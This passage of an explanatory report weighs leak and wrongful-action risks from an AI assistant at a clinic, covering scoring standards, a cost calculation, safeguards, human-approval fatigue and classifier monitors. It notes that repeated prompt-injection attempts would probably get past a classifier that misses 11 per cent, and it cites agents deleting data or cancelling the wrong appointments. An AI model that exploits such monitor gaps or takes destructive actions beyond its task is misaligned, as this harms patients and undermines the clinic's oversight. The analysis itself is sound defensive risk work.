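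Outside a sandbox, usually nobody has written down *P*, the list of permitted changes. A clinic can compare Monday's calendar with Tuesday's, but it can't tell which of the 40 cancellations were mistakes unless it knows what staff asked for. Zhang and Jiang recommend giving both the agent and its safety software a machine-readable record of what the owner possesses, whom they trust and which actions they have approved. Alhindi's AgentDojo experiment, in which the operating system had information about which functions each task needed, shows how much such information can help.

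People may disagree about what a request permits even when it is written down. Chen and colleagues had three reviewers judge 50 candidate tasks, partly on whether the harm lay outside what the user would expect. The reviewers' agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three receptionists at the clinic would probably disagree to a similar degree about whether "sort out Thursday's patients" lets the assistant move a follow-up appointment scheduled for the following week.

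## How should a deployer weigh and reduce the two risks together?

A clinic that has tested its assistant for leaks and wrongful changes still has to decide which problem to spend money on first. Established scoring methods put both harms on one scale, but they leave out things the clinic needs to know, such as whether it could recover. The clinic's own rough calculation is more useful, although the result can depend on a single safeguard, such as a separate backup. Asking a person to approve every step helps less than it seems, because reviewers in one test missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

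### What the standard scores leave out

US federal agencies rate their systems under *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), published by NIST, the US government's standards agency. For each of three security goals (confidentiality, integrity and availability), an agency rates how badly a failure would hurt its work, its assets or individuals. The rating is low for a limited effect, moderate for a serious one and high for a severe or catastrophic one. If a system holds several types of information, the agency uses the highest rating for each goal.

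FIPS 199 keeps the three ratings separate. NIST's later standard FIPS 200, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), uses the highest of the three as the level of the whole system, and agencies choose their safeguards by that level. NIST's reason is that a failure of one goal usually affects the others, as when a thief uses a leaked password to alter records.

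The single level doesn't show which harm is the main concern. In NIST's FIPS 199 examples, police investigation files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, while a power plant's control system rates moderate for confidentiality and high for the other two. A system holding only the police files and the power plant's system would both be rated high-impact, although the main danger is leaks for the police files and false readings or shutdowns for the plant.

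FIPS 199 has a bigger gap for agents, because its ratings depend on the information a system holds and not on what the system can do. NIST excluded running programs from the ratings "in the interest of simplification", assuming that rating the information would capture the worst case. The clinic's answer-only assistant and the version that can act use the same records, so they would get the same rating.

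Security teams rate individual software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) from FIRST, an association of incident response teams. Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, first for the flawed system and then for any other systems the attack affects. The second set of ratings suits agents, because a planted instruction in the clinic's booking form might cause damage in the messaging service. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the ratings behind it, so a reader can see whether a 7 stands for a leak or a deletion.

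But CVSS covers only flaws that an attacker exploits. When the assistant cancels the wrong Dr Lind's appointments, there may be no flaw to score. FIRST also excludes the number of customers affected, the money lost and any legal duties, and leaves users to weigh those. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists recovery among the supplemental ratings, which don't change the score. A user can raise a score if a flaw could injure someone, but only through the integrity or availability ratings. That option would not apply if a leak let a violent former partner find a patient's new address.

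OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, is adapting CVSS for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to 19 March. The method starts from a flaw's CVSS score, B, and adds part of the distance between B and 10:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

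- F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how far the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are and how long it keeps memories.
- T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if neither is true.
- M runs from 1 for weak or missing safeguards down to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant towards inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but F is 6.5 and T is 0.97, so the AIVSS score is 7.1.

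The tools factor is 0 for an agent with read-only tools, which is sensible for action harm but too low for disclosure, as EchoLeak showed. None of the ten factors covers whether anyone can undo the harm, which Singapore's framework for agents does count. Another problem is that the assessor must use one value of M for both harms, even when a safeguard reduces only one of them. Suppose a flaw would let an attacker either copy or delete the clinic's records, and the score before safeguards is 9.0. A well-tested backup deals with the deletion but not the copying. The final score is 7.5 if the assessor rates the safeguards as partial and 6.0 if strong, and neither score is accurate for both harms.

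The formula starts from a CVSS score even for risks that need no attacker, such as OWASP's example of an agent that misreads "clear cache" as an order to delete everything. It also narrows the range of scores. In OWASP's ten worked examples, all with M set to 1, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. OWASP warns that the scores rank risks but don't measure their size, and that averaging them is meaningless. So the clinic can't add up its leak scores and compare the total with its deletion scores.

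### A calculation for the clinic

Losses from disclosure and action harms can be added together if both are expressed in money. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) recommends a method that financial firms already use, which separates causes, events and consequences. Prompt injection is a cause, and the leak or unauthorised payment that follows is an event. The firm then estimates how often each event could happen and what it would realistically cost.

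For an everyday error, the expected yearly cost is *n* × *p* × *L*, where *n* is the number of tasks a year, *p* the chance of an error in each task and *L* the loss that remains after recovery. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant sends 20,000 messages a year and one in 2,000 reveals something to a person who should not know it. If each of those ten leaks leaves a loss of $2,000, the yearly cost is $20,000. The assistant also changes 10,000 appointments a year and gets one in 200 wrong. Staff can usually rebook the patient, which keeps the average loss to $100 and the yearly cost to $5,000. The wrong changes happen five times as often as the leaks but cost a quarter as much in total.

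The clinic in this example also faces two rare events. An export of every patient's record has a 1 in 500 chance in a given year and would cost $5 million. A deletion of every record has a 1 in 100 chance in a given year and would cost $3 million. A separate backup would reduce the cost of a deletion to $100,000, which covers the disruption, but it would also give thieves another copy to steal, raising the chance of the export to 1 in 400.

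| Event | Type of harm | Yearly cost without a separate backup | Yearly cost with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message reveals too much | Disclosure | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wrong appointment change | Action | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Export of all records | Disclosure | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| Deletion of all records | Action | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $65,000 | $38,500 |

Without the backup, full deletion is the most expensive event, and action harm costs slightly more than disclosure harm ($35,000 a year against $30,000). The backup makes full deletion the least expensive event and cuts action harm to $6,000, but its extra leak risk raises disclosure harm to $32,500, more than five times as much. The backup is therefore worth up to $26,500 a year to the clinic.

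The ranking depends heavily on a guess about the yearly chance of a full deletion. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, disclosure would be the larger risk with or without a backup, and the backup would save only $400 a year. Testing won't settle the figure, because at 30,000 tasks a year, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 is about one in three million per task. The clinic would need roughly nine million tests without a deletion to rule out a higher chance, so it can only try a range of figures and see whether its decision changes.

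I would buy the backup even if the yearly chance of the loss were 1 in 1,000, because losing $3 million would close many small clinics. The expected cost of $3,000 a year doesn't reflect that risk.

*L* should also include patients' losses. If the clinic counts only its own bills, a leak that nobody traces back to it adds nothing to *L*, and the calculation will favour whichever harm is easiest to hide.

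### Which safeguard reduces which harm?

Most safeguards mainly reduce either disclosure harms or action harms. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), for example, describes a design with a separate mechanism for each. The software uses labels to track sensitive data from one tool call to the next so that it can block a leak, and it saves the existing state before a destructive action so that someone can restore it.

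| Safeguard at the clinic | Effect on disclosure harm | Effect on action harm |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns names and times but no medical notes | Reduces it | Little |
| Each message can go only to the patient it concerns | Reduces it | Little |
| Assistant can change only one doctor's calendar | Little | Reduces it |
| Preview lists every appointment that will change | Little | Reduces it |
| Changes go through in small batches, with a check after each | Limits the number of people affected | Limits the damage |
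| Separate backup | None, and adds a copy to protect | Limits the loss from deletion |
| Least privilege for reading and writing | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Human approval | Reduces it if the reviewer sees the contents and recipient | Reduces it if the reviewer sees the full effect |

Limiting which fields the assistant receives is the most dependable protection against leaks, because the assistant can't reveal a diagnosis it was never given. But appointment details can still hint at the diagnosis.

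A destination check has to compare the recipient with the person the information is about. A list of approved telephone numbers would not be enough, since an attacker may be a patient whose own number is on the list. *GapLeak*'s check on forms and Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware gate also work at the point where data would leave the system.

On the action side, a preview would have exposed the mistake with Maria Holt's treatment sessions if it had shown six cancellations and not just the series number. Small batches help when nobody notices the problem in advance. Software firms use this approach in staged deployment, releasing a new version to a few users first. If the assistant cancels one appointment and the receptionist sees the wrong doctor's name, the other five stay booked. Small batches only limit a leak, because the first recipient of the wrong record has still read it.

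Neither group of safeguards can replace the other. A backup can't recall a sent email, and a privacy filter that looks for names and diagnoses will pass the command "delete_all_records" because the command contains no personal information.

Least privilege reduces both risks because it limits what an agent can read as well as what it can write. FIPS 200 required it in 2006, in wording that fits agents well. NIST told agencies to limit access to authorised users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", and to limit the kinds of transactions they could carry out. The standard listed backups as a separate requirement.

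### Do people read what they approve?

Approval could in principle stop any leak or harmful change, if the reviewer pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop looking closely at them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests.

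That figure is weak evidence by itself because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those. A test with commands known to be dangerous is much better evidence. According to the software blog Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

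Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because reviewers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. This may be because a line of code is hard to judge out of context. A receptionist can understand "cancel Maria Holt's next six sessions" at a glance and might do better, so the percentages may not apply to the clinic.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a program that checks each command and lets the safe ones run without asking the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), and its catch rate did not fall as sessions went on. In August 2026, Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default on several plans. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that customers produce more code in auto mode. The catch rate also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier blocks.

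Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands it missed. He separates accidental damage from prompt injection. Catching 89 per cent of dangerous commands removes most of the loss from accidents, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, 20 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89²⁰).

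Putting a tired reviewer behind the classifier adds little. If the reviewer caught 13.6 per cent of what the classifier missed, the share getting through would fall from 11 to 9.5 per cent. The clinic would gain more by asking reviewers to approve fewer actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine actions, which were about 90 per cent of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. With 30,000 actions over 250 working days, the same split would cut the clinic's requests from 120 a day to 12.

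It may also help to ask users to approve a whole job at once. Users in Anthropic's data rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Hyrax concludes that people read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That is plausible, though a user may also reject a safe plan because she wants the job done differently. For Dr Lind's patients, the assistant could show one list of six names, times and draft messages instead of asking for twelve separate approvals.

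### Should safety depend on the model at all?

Li and Zhao want checks outside the model because they think training can't teach it what authority it has. Fokou reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that an attacker may take over the model completely. He argues that instructions and training improve a model's judgement but don't restrict what it can do. In his design, the model can only propose actions. A separate program, which the model can't read or alter, decides whether to carry them out.

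To test this, Fokou left the model out and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checking program, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The program blocked 98.9 per cent with its default settings and all of them with its strictest settings. The default settings produced no false alarms. Safety instructions in a prompt would have blocked none, but that was built into the test, which left out the model meant to follow them. Fokou was also evaluating his own software, so the case for checking tool calls outside the model rests more on the principle than on these numbers.

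Honest mistakes are the strongest reason to also rely on training. Fokou grants that methods working through the model are effective against accidental misuse. A checking program that lets the assistant edit both doctors' calendars will not stop it from changing the wrong Dr Lind's, but a more careful model might ask the receptionist which one they meant. Outside checks also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability.

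The two camps differ less in practice than in their arguments. Fokou's program applies fixed rules first, then classifiers, and uses a language model for the hardest cases. Like that program, Anthropic's classifier is separate from the agent it checks. Both designs rely on a trained system's judgement when no fixed rule fits, so the camps mostly disagree about how much a deployer should leave to that judgement.

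The clinic's invented figures suggest using outside controls and a more accurate model for different risks. A fixed limit on how many records the assistant can open in a day would nearly eliminate the risk of a full export, and a separate backup would remove most of the cost of a full deletion. Neither control depends on the model behaving well. That leaves about $25,000 a year from misdirected details and wrong appointments, nearly all of it from actions the assistant has permission to take. A more accurate model would reduce that cost directly, while an outside check could do so only if it could compare each action with what the receptionist had meant.
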